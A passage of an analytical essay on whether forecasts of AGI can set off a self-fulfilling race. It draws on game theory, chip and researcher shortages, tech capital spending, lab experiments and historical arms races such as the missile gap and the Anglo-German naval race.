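His silence also makes matters slightly worse. When he says nothing, B learns that A is not one of the cautious sides he would have provoked. All of those sides would have held back without him, so B now has less reason to expect restraint from A. A peace advocate has no influence in this model, because everyone knows that he would try to calm B whatever he had learned about A, and so B learns nothing from his message.

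Both sides would be better off ignoring the provocateur, but Baliga and Sjöström explain why the two sides may be unable to agree to do so. Even a side that planned to race would want its rival to calm down, so an appeal for calm does not reveal a side's intentions. A leader who fails to react may also look weak to voters.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, may be an example. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a long campaign by AI executives, who benefit from the idea of a race with China. Wang had known interests and inside knowledge, as Baliga and Sjöström's model requires, but he was trying to persuade Washington directly. The provocateur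 in their model works by alarming the other side. The advertisement would have worked that way only if Chinese leaders took it as evidence of what the United States was about to do.

### Does talking about a race help to cause one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised this concern well before the current forecasts. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they distinguish the dangers of an actual race from those of the "AI race narrative". They argue that both the race and the narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They suggest that researchers look for ways to describe AI development that encourage collaboration instead.

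The game theory supports part of this argument. When American politicians describe AI as a race that must have a winner, Chinese officials may raise their estimate of how many Americans would race regardless of what China did. Through the multiplier effect, a small increase in that estimate can lead cautious actors to race. The officials don't have to believe the description, as long as they think other people will act on it.

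Talk of a race can speed up a contest that it did not start. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* acknowledges that the rhetoric reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of talented researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead the world in AI. American officials had also thought of technology as a competition with China for more than a decade, so AI companies did not need to invent the idea. Both are plausible objections to the claim that the talk creates the race, but neither shows that the talk has no effect.

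Ordinary news coverage cannot show how much the talk matters, because people also talk more about a race when the race itself intensifies. Better evidence would come from cases where the talk changed while spending plans, products and export policies did not. The lab leaders' calls for a slower pace in September 2026 come closer to such a case than another year of race rhetoric would.

### Should forecasters keep quiet?

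If public forecasts can set off a race, perhaps people who expect AGI soon should not publish their reasons. One participant in an online debate argued that an investor convinced of short timelines, but not of the danger, will rush to put money into AI. A forecaster who turns out to be wrong also loses credibility for the next warning. Saffron Huang raised a different objection in response to *AI 2027*. In the introduction to her Reboot interview, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she calls attempts to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes".

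In a footnote quoted in a comment on *se gyges response to ai 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues deny "hoping to create a self-fulfilling-prophecy effect" and say they hope their scenario does not come true. This addresses their motives, but in the models above a forecast can start a race whatever its author intended.

A better defence of publishing forecasts is that silence would not remove the belief that AGI is near. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If independent forecasters stopped publishing, the public would hear about timelines mainly from companies raising money to build AGI. Rivals would also keep watching each other's spending and hiring. Silence can also be informative. The AI Futures Project had planned to update its forecasts every quarter, so readers would have noticed if it had stopped.

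Secrecy also has dangers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, experts debate whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model gives a reason to worry about ambiguity, since fear spreads through the whole population only when each side is unsure of the other. More accurate public information can also make restraint possible. In the earlier table, two labs that both put θ at 0.4 would race if the public estimate was 0.5 with an error of 0.20. With an error of 0.15, they could both hold back if each expected the other to.

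Good news about restraint also has a larger effect when it is public. If the public estimate in the first row rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.27. A public warning that AGI is dangerous could have this effect if it convinced labs that they had more to gain from mutual restraint and that their rivals thought so too. Lifland and colleagues tried to send such a warning in November 2026, when they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Governments and voters are unlikely to demand a pause if the people who see the need for one don't say so publicly.

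The same post warned that China would probably be able to steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. A reader who feared China might take this as a reason to pause before there was anything to steal, or as a reason to hurry and tighten security. Forecasters cannot control which conclusion readers draw, but they can avoid making a forecast seem more certain than it is. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

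The case for silence is stronger for technical details. Someone who explains exactly why AGI is near may also reveal how to build it, which would help a lab that wanted to race even if none of its rivals had read the explanation. A famous politician who announces that a focused project could now build AGI might do similar harm without giving any details, by making it common knowledge that governments are considering such a project. An independent forecaster who publishes a range of dates and the evidence for it adds much less to what the labs already know.

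## Do contests for chips, researchers and capability work like bank runs?

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank run depends on four features: the bank's money can run out, early depositors get paid in full, each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave, and the bank cannot undo the sale of its investments. AI labs' contests for chips, researchers and the lead in capabilities share some of these features, but rarely all four.

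### Places in the queue for chips

AI needs processors, memory and electricity, and in 2026 buyers were queuing for all three. *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, could meet only about 70% of demand in August. The Korean company SK hynix had requests for more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, as it could supply. Its memory was sold out through 2029 if deals still under negotiation are counted, according to *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). The queue for power was even longer, and in July *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

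Buyers benefit from ordering memory chips early. By the start of August, the three big memory makers had allocated all their 2027 output of working memory, according to 鲍's article *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Buyers put down deposits and typically got 60–70% of what they wanted. Some companies didn't know that July and August were the key months for securing supply. An industry source said that buyers who did know kept quiet, because more buyers would mean less for each. A line outside a bank is visible and draws more depositors, but this queue was partly hidden, so a lab couldn't conclude from its rivals' silence that they were holding back.

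Rationing can lead a lab to order more because it expects other labs to do so. In a hypothetical example, two labs each need 50 units, and a supplier divides 70 units in proportion to their orders. If both order 50, each gets 35. If one orders 100 instead, it gets about 47 and the other gets about 23. The second lab then has to order 100 to get back to 35, though neither lab has changed its mind about AGI. Deposits discourage inflated orders by making them more expensive.

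Higher prices can discourage a run on chips. A bank pays each early withdrawal the same amount, however long the line, but memory makers charge more when demand rises. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, describes contract prices surging in 2026. A rival's order therefore makes chips more valuable to a lab but also more expensive. Suppose a block of chips is worth $10 billion to a lab if its rival doesn't expand and $13 billion if it does, because the lab would otherwise fall behind. If the rival's order raises the price from $11 billion to $12 billion, the lab should buy only if it expects its rival to buy, as in a bank run. If the order raises the price to $14 billion, the lab shouldn't buy either way.

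Shortages also weaken the effect of one lab's restraint. Suppose buyers want 100 chips and only 70 exist. If a lab cancels its order for 20, the others still want 80, so they take all 70. The same number of chips go into data centres, but the cautious lab's rivals own more of them.

These purchases are hard to undo. Samsung's long-term contracts run for at least five years, involve upfront payments and cover 60–70% of its future capacity, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026). A company that signed one because it expected AGI by 2028 would still owe the money if it changed its mind in 2027. But the contract would commit it only indirectly to racing, because it could use the hardware to serve customers instead of training more powerful models.

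### Researchers who can leave again

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a superintelligence lab and hired eight OpenAI researchers within two weeks. In an internal memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared this to a burglary, according to *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), a Chinese account of the hiring contest. Press reports put the largest pay packages at up to $300 million over four years, although Meta's chief technology officer and some of the recruits denied stories of $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's hiring gave OpenAI a reason to respond, and Chen also wrote in the memo, which *Wired* published, that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", meaning pay.

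The contest continued in 2026, and Google was among the companies that lost researchers. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported that in one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other researchers to start a company. 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, cites an Axios report that low morale and staff departures had helped delay Gemini 3.5 Pro.

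Experienced researchers are scarce, but they can change employers again after a lab hires them. Google paid about $2.7 billion in a 2024 licensing deal that brought Shazeer back from his own start-up, and he left again about 20 months later. A lab that fails to hire a researcher this year can make another offer next year, so it has less reason to hurry than a depositor, who cannot withdraw money once the bank has run out.

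The moves also have a simpler explanation than a race to AGI. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), relaying a Business Insider analysis, attributes them mainly to potential gains on shares. Google was already worth more than $4 trillion, so its stock had less room to grow than pre-IPO shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), Amodei warned Anthropic staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission.

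The closest thing to a bank run in the hiring contest may happen inside a single lab. Suppose a researcher's shares will be worth $10 million if her colleagues stay but only $2 million if many of them leave, and a rival offers her $5 million. She should stay if she expects the others to stay, and leave if she expects many of them to leave. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. Those departures look like a run, but people had other reasons to go. Lilian Weng, one of the four, said she was exhausted, though two days later she was reported to be joining OpenAI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, called keeping his team stable perhaps his biggest risk.

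A run of this kind slows the lab people leave and speeds up the one they join, so it can change who leads without making AGI arrive sooner.

### Releases that answer releases

The contest for capability is most visible in the dates on which labs release models. The scarce resource is time in the lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A lab that is three months late can still sell its model, and releasing early can backfire. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a rival product. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day.

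Labs respond to each other's releases. After DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" and postponed work on advertising and other products in order to improve ChatGPT.

It is less clear how much these responses sped up the underlying research. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after Altman's comment on DeepSeek, but he had already promised it for about that time. The company released GPT-5.2 ten days after the code red, but its head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the model had been in development for months and the code red was not the reason for its release date. Releasing a finished model a few weeks early does not bring AGI a few weeks closer. The code red also moved staff from one commercial product to another, which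 any company might do when a competitor improves.

The evidence that rivals affect caution is better. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days, and people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. In the same month, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework set conditions for doing so, including a public explanation, but the provision is still a lab's written acknowledgement of strategic complementarity. It covers only a rival's recklessness and does not address what OpenAI would do if a rival became more careful.

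A lab can withdraw a product after releasing it, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded or make competitors forget that a method works.

### From belief to money to progress

The three contests depend on what labs expect each other to do. Investors' expectations of AGI can create a separate loop, in which confidence attracts money that funds progress, and that progress strengthens confidence.

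Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their planned spending for the full year also grew.

| Company | 2026 spending planned in January | Planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
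| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

All four companies may have raised their plans in reaction to each other, or because they all saw the same demand. Fitzgerald found that executives never mentioned superintelligence on the latest Amazon and Google earnings calls. Amazon instead talked about its cloud business, which it thought could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But belief in AGI may still affect cloud companies through their customers, since an order that a lab places because it is confident in AGI looks like any other order. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of its backlog of commercial contracts.

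The four companies used to pay for nearly all of this out of their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, has fallen by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and they now borrow heavily. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated in November that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also estimated that the companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

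Whether this money buys progress depends on how much progress comes from computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied language models released between 2012 and 2023, and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to more computing power and the rest to better methods. Spending may account for more than that, because researchers also need chips to test new methods. But if METR's guess is right and AI's own contribution to research explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, progress may come to depend less on what investors believe. Higher prices also absorb some of the extra spending. If spending rose by 84% while prices rose by 30%, buyers would get about 42% more hardware.

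For a forecast to be fully self-fulfilling, the loop has to be strong enough that each year taken off the forecast brings AGI a year closer. In the earlier example, AGI would have arrived in 2045, and a forecast 15 years earlier, of 2030, brought it forward by only seven years, to 2038. If investors noticed and corrected their forecast to 2038, spending would fall and AGI would slip to about 2042. Further corrections would delay it again, until the forecast and the arrival date were both back at 2045. A weak loop can bring AGI forward for as long as investors stay too optimistic, but it cannot make their forecast come true.

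Moore's law was a shared forecast that guided investment. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s, chipmakers published joint roadmaps that told suppliers what equipment the industry would need and when. Each company had to keep up because it expected the others to, and Moore said his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without it. Although the roadmaps helped coordinate thousands of suppliers, physical limits stopped processor clock speeds from rising quickly after the mid-2000s, and the industry ended its international roadmap in 2016.

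Moore's law was also tested often, because each new generation of chips either met the target or missed it, and customers paid for those that met it. Investors in AGI can see models improve and revenue grow, but they can't tell from either exactly how far away AGI is, so an overoptimistic forecast could last longer.

### What could break the loop

Technical limits could stop a self-fulfilling race first. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times as much training computation reduced a standard measure of a language model's prediction error by only about 11%. Small reductions have brought large gains in ability, but each one requires far more computation than the last. Companies also can't immediately buy computing capacity that hasn't been built. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering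 capacity.

Investors might also lose confidence in profits while still expecting AGI, because competition between labs could pass most of the benefits of better models to customers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes "repeated swings" in what investors expect AI companies to earn. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered.

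AI companies may also be making capital more expensive for themselves. The Bank thinks they are borrowing so much that they may be pushing up interest rates around the world, including on their own future loans. This effect looks too small to stop them by itself. One extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds costs about $3 billion a year, compared with planned spending of more than $720 billion. A refusal by lenders to lend at all would matter more.

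That could turn into a real run. Data centres take years to pay for themselves, and a lender who doubts that others will keep lending has reason to stop too. The Bank calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when a supplier helps to finance its own customers. Nvidia had made $390 billion of commitments by November, or $540 billion including those to customers, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). A loss of confidence could therefore hit suppliers and customers together. Bondholders cannot demand their money back overnight as depositors can, so a run would probably be slower than one on a bank. A run would also slow AI development, whereas the fear of a rival speeds it up.

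### Where the comparison with a bank fails

Each depositor in Diamond's example is one of a hundred, and her choice alone changes almost nothing. Four companies account for the $210 billion of quarterly spending, and each publishes its plans every three months. If one of them cut its spending sharply, the others would know within weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this visibility lets one firm start a slowdown by stopping first. But a large company can also start a rush by itself, as Meta did in hiring.

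Chip supply also differs from a bank's deposits because it can grow in response to demand. Withdrawals force a bank to sell its investments early and leave less for everyone, but advance orders for chips help pay for new factories. NVIDIA (2026) says that its agreements with two suppliers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, support extra capacity for substrates, the layers that connect chips to circuit boards. Buyers who place orders because they fear a shortage can therefore help end it. This takes time, and the American memory maker Micron expects supply to remain tight beyond 2027 (Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*). If buyers have overestimated demand, a glut will follow and chips will become cheaper, including for any lab that still wants to race.

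Running is also the safe choice for a depositor. If she withdraws from a bank that survives, she still gets back more than she put in. A company that builds data centres for an AGI that doesn't arrive could lose far more than one that waits, unless it can use them for something else, as cloud companies mostly can. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, which sell computing to customers who don't need AGI. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing, partly because the company could use spare infrastructure for other things. Fear of falling behind may also have been part of his reasoning. Labs that sell little besides AI have fewer alternatives, so their spending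 depends more on what they and their investors expect.

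## Have experiments or history shown races started by expectations?

The game theory above assumes that players can follow long chains of reasoning about each other. Economists have tested that assumption by paying students to play similar games, and other researchers have had people act out an AI race. Historians can also now compare what governments feared during past arms races with what their rivals were doing.

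### Do people follow the predicted cutoffs?

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, had 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona play a coordination game in groups of 15. In one version, each student chose repeatedly between a sure payment of 20 points and a gamble that paid Y points, but only if enough of the group took it. Y was between 10 and 90 and changed each time. The gamble paid off if at least ten of the 15 took it when Y was 42, or at least seven when Y was 54. Taking the gamble stands for restraint, like investing in Morris and Shin's example. In about half of the sessions everybody saw Y, and in the rest each student saw a private reading that could be off by up to 10.

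About 92% of the time, a student's choices fitted a simple cutoff: they gambled when the number they saw was above it and took the sure payment otherwise. With private readings, theory predicts a cutoff of about 42. When everybody sees Y, theory allows any cutoff from 20 to 76, so groups guided only by their expectations of each other could have settled on very different cutoffs, but they did not. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), reports that the cutoffs were about equally predictable under both conditions. Public information lowered the average cutoff by 2.45 points, which made a successful gamble about three percentage points more likely.

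This is evidence against the worry that public information by itself makes a group's behaviour erratic, but it does not test what happens when a group that has been cooperating hears alarming news. People may react to public news less than theory predicts. In another experiment, Heinemann found that people kept using private signals in a pure coordination game, which prevented them from coordinating fully.

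Larger stakes had a bigger effect than public information. Heinemann's *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games* reports results from two extra sessions in which students received a euro per point for one decision from each half. The table shows the cutoffs when the sure payment was 20.

| What students saw | Predicted cutoff | Ordinary sessions | High-stakes session |
|---|---|---|---|
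| A private reading | 42 | 42 | 56 |
| The true number | 44 (the limit as private errors shrink) | 38 | 47 |

When more money was at stake, students wanted a better prize before they would rely on each other. Heinemann ran only one high-stakes session of each kind, so the size of the change is uncertain. But if the change is real, experiments with ordinary stakes may make restraint look easier than it would be for labs and states, which risk far more than students.

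Groups were also bolder in the harder version, by about 5 points, if they had first played one in which fewer people had to cooperate. Heinemann and colleagues think these students may have learned to trust the group in the easier version, although they might also have carried over a rule of thumb. Heinemann and colleagues also describe experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which pairs reached the best outcome even in unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 did so only after coordinating well in other versions of the game. There are more than two leading AI labs, but far fewer than 14.

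Labs and states are also unequal. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found that global-game theory gave poor guidance in games with unequal players and even predicted some changes in the wrong direction. The Laplacian rule, which assumes that every possible share of the other players choosing an action is equally likely, predicted individual choices better.

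### Does talking prevent an arms race?

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the multiplier effect directly. In the experiment, 160 students in Birmingham each played a version of Baliga and Sjöström's arms race once. Each student had a 10% chance of being a determined racer, a 40% chance of being someone who should arm at even a small risk of facing a determined racer, and a 50% chance of being more cautious. Students knew these odds but not their opponent's type. In the version where fear should have spread to everyone, 65% armed. When pairs could exchange messages first, only 7.5% armed.

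The 65% figure is weak evidence against the multiplier effect. With Khan's payoffs, a cautious student who expected only the two other types to arm would have earned 8.5 points on average whether they armed or held back, so holding back was a reasonable choice. Khan also ran a version that slightly lowered cautious students' payoff from arming, giving them more reason to hold back. In that version 55% armed, but the difference from 65% could easily be due to chance.

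The effect of talk is harder to dismiss, and it is larger than purely selfish incentives would suggest. A determined racer gains by promising restraint and then racing, so a free promise should reveal little. *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap* (Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli, 2021) tested this with 200 people in Düsseldorf over 15 rounds. In each round, half of the players on average were determined racers, and the others wanted to cooperate if their partner would. In theory, free promises should not have raised cooperative players' maximum earnings, but promises that carried a small fee should have, because only players who meant them would pay.

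Cooperative players earned an average of 21.7 points without promises, 26.8 when promises carried a fee and 30.8 when they were free. Free promises worked because determined racers made them only 43% of the time, although lying would have benefited them. Kirchsteiger and colleagues infer that about half of the players were unwilling to make a promise they would break. Nobody knows whether the same is true of executives and officials, who may feel that a duty to shareholders or to their country outweighs a promise to a rival.

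Khan describes a 2001 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which agreements often failed when each player wanted the other to cooperate, regardless of what that player planned to do. Labs in an AI race are in the same position. Khan also tested whether a third party could provoke an arms race, as in Baliga and Sjöström's later model. In some versions of the experiment, more students chose to arm after a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

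### Two simulated AI races

In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported on 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who always chose it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower for players who chose it less often.

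After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time. The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time when it was 10%. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The prize may explain why a high maximum risk had so little effect. If both participants play safe in every round of a nine-round race, each gets 59 points, including half of the prize. If one of them plays unsafe just once, that participant wins the whole prize unless they lose everything, which has only a 10% chance even in the 90% group. Their average is about 99 points. Being slightly less safe than a rival was therefore very profitable, whatever participants expected the rival to do.

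In exploratory analysis, the odds that a participant would play unsafe were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Strategic complementarity would produce this pattern, but so would a mix of reckless and careful pairs. When the researchers accounted for differences between pairs, the effect was weaker, and for participants who had just played safe it narrowly missed statistical significance.

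Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, participants who were behind were more likely to play unsafe next, but this difference was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices. Participants who had just played unsafe were slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead. The experiment also did not measure, before each choice, what participants expected their rivals to do, so it cannot distinguish fear of a rival from imitation or retaliation.

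Role-play allows more realistic choices but gives researchers less control over them. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game, teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games between 2020 and 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, they often cheated. Governments that were losing sometimes attacked the leader.

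The facilitators usually asked teams whether they wanted to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns. No team did, though many of those players worried about AI safety in real life. Some teams did agree to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better. This fits the argument that restraint becomes harder as the most advanced AI gets closer, but part of the pattern came from the game's design. The designers deliberately had companies race ahead unless governments acted, gave teams conditions for winning, and had facilitators secretly ask each party to an agreement whether it would cheat. Three of the designers also ran the games and helped write the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The results show how a race can develop among informed people, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is.

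Experiments with students have a related limit. They can show how people behave in a coordination game because researchers set the payoffs and explain them to everyone. Labs and states disagree about how dangerous AGI is and what winning would be worth, so no experiment can establish which game they are in. Boards, ministries and legislatures also shape their choices. These bodies can delay a panicked decision, but they can also keep a race going after the reason for it has disappeared.

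### The fear of a German atomic bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard helped draft, noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it now controlled. The following March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little of the right kind of uranium. In their memorandum, they gave a clearly preemptive motive for building one. They argued that Germany might already be working on a bomb and that the only effective answer was the threat of a similar weapon, so Britain should start production quickly even if it did not intend to attack with it.

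Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the work to a civilian research council. The historian Mark Walker found that the project never grew to an industrial scale, and its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In August 1945, British intelligence secretly recorded captured German physicists at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, as they heard about Hiroshima. The transcripts, which Britain released in 1992, show that several did not believe the news at first.

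An exaggerated fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one. It did not start a race with Germany, because German leaders knew too little about the American project to respond to it. The fear was not foolish, since the two countries were soon at war and Germany had some of the world's best physicists.

The project also continued after the fear of a German bomb had faded. In late 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left around that time because Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, had already spent a great deal on the bomb, and had begun to think about the Soviet Union.

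In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He took this as a sign of a secret weapons project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Soviet spies supplied much stronger evidence of the American project. The American bomb, built partly out of fear of Germany, thus gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own, although Stalin might have wanted one anyway.

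### The missile gap

The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 convinced many Americans that they were falling behind. In August 1958, a National Intelligence Estimate, since declassified, judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that Soviet factories produced missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

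Satellite photographs soon showed that the gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, and historians now think that only about four were ready. Khrushchev had hoped to deter the United States cheaply by bluffing, but the bluff gave it a reason to build more missiles.

The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By around 1970, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A forecast that was badly wrong in 1958 therefore came partly true a decade late, after the United States had acted on it.

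Both build-ups have other explanations. The Kennedy administration settled on the final number of Minuteman missiles after it knew there was no missile gap, so the mistaken estimate cannot be the whole cause. In *Politics and Force Levels*, the historian Desmond Ball attributes the number largely to domestic bargaining. The Air Force wanted many more missiles, and McNamara doubted that he could get a smaller force through Congress. Having to back down in the Cuban crisis of 1962 gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to catch up. The false belief probably helped to start the American build-up, but bureaucratic interests and real hostility then sustained it.

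### The naval race and Churchill's holiday

From 1898, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz built up a German battle fleet to rival Britain's. After 1905, a new Liberal government in Britain tried restraint, cutting orders for large warships from the planned four a year to three, and then to two in 1908. Germany raised its orders from three to four. If Germany had been building mainly because it expected Britain to build, it should have slowed too. This was an imperfect test, because Britain still had a much larger navy and had recently launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete and gave Germany a better chance of catching up.

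Expectations had a clearer effect in 1909. The British Admiralty feared that Germany was building warships faster than it admitted and might have as many as 21 modern battleships and battlecruisers by 1912. Germany had promised contracts for two ships early, but Winston Churchill later acknowledged that it had no secret building programme. Some of the alarm came from H. H. Mulliner, who had been warning officials about the growing capacity of the German manufacturer Krupp and who ran an armaments company that stood to gain from new orders. Britain ordered eight large ships, though some ministers had wanted only four.

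In 1912 Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would drop five of its own large ships if Germany did not build the three it planned for the following year. He repeated the idea in 1913, and Germany refused. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. A holiday would also have preserved Britain's lead, which Tirpitz had spent his career trying to reduce.

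Better information about British intentions would probably not have changed Germany's answer. In talks earlier in 1912, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for naval limits, and Britain refused. The historian Volker Berghahn also traces Tirpitz's plan to domestic politics, since a popular fleet could rally support for the monarchy and weaken parliament's control over spending. Germany slowed its naval building shortly before the First World War because its army needed the money. The false alarm of 1909 enlarged a race that already had other causes.

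### A race that stopped

Famous arms races are a biased sample, because races that never happened attract less attention. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned expensive new battleships, and a second naval race seemed likely. In November 1921, on the opening day of a conference in Washington, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by proposing a ten-year pause in battleship building. He named the ships that each country should scrap, including 30 American ones. The resulting treaty limited the three battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3, and the limits lasted until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936.

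Domestic pressures can drive a race, but here they favoured restraint. Voters wanted lower taxes, Congress was reluctant to pay for the American ships, and Britain had large war debts. Battleships also took years to build, in shipyards that foreigners could watch. The countries still competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Hughes's offer succeeded where Churchill's had failed, partly because none of the three governments was as determined to change the balance of power as Tirpitz had been.

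A race that leaders publicly predict can also fail to happen. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 1980, fewer than ten did. His warning may have been what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, a prediction that keeps itself from coming true, since fear that nuclear weapons would spread helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Or it may have been wrong from the start, because many countries that could have built a bomb had little use for one or had an ally to protect them.

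## Do the United States and China expect the same thing?

By 1961, American analysts could count Soviet missile launchers in satellite photographs. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI that way, and tests of what AI systems can do are often imprecise. The United States and China therefore judge each other largely by plans, purchases and speeches, which are easy to misread.

### What Washington wants to win

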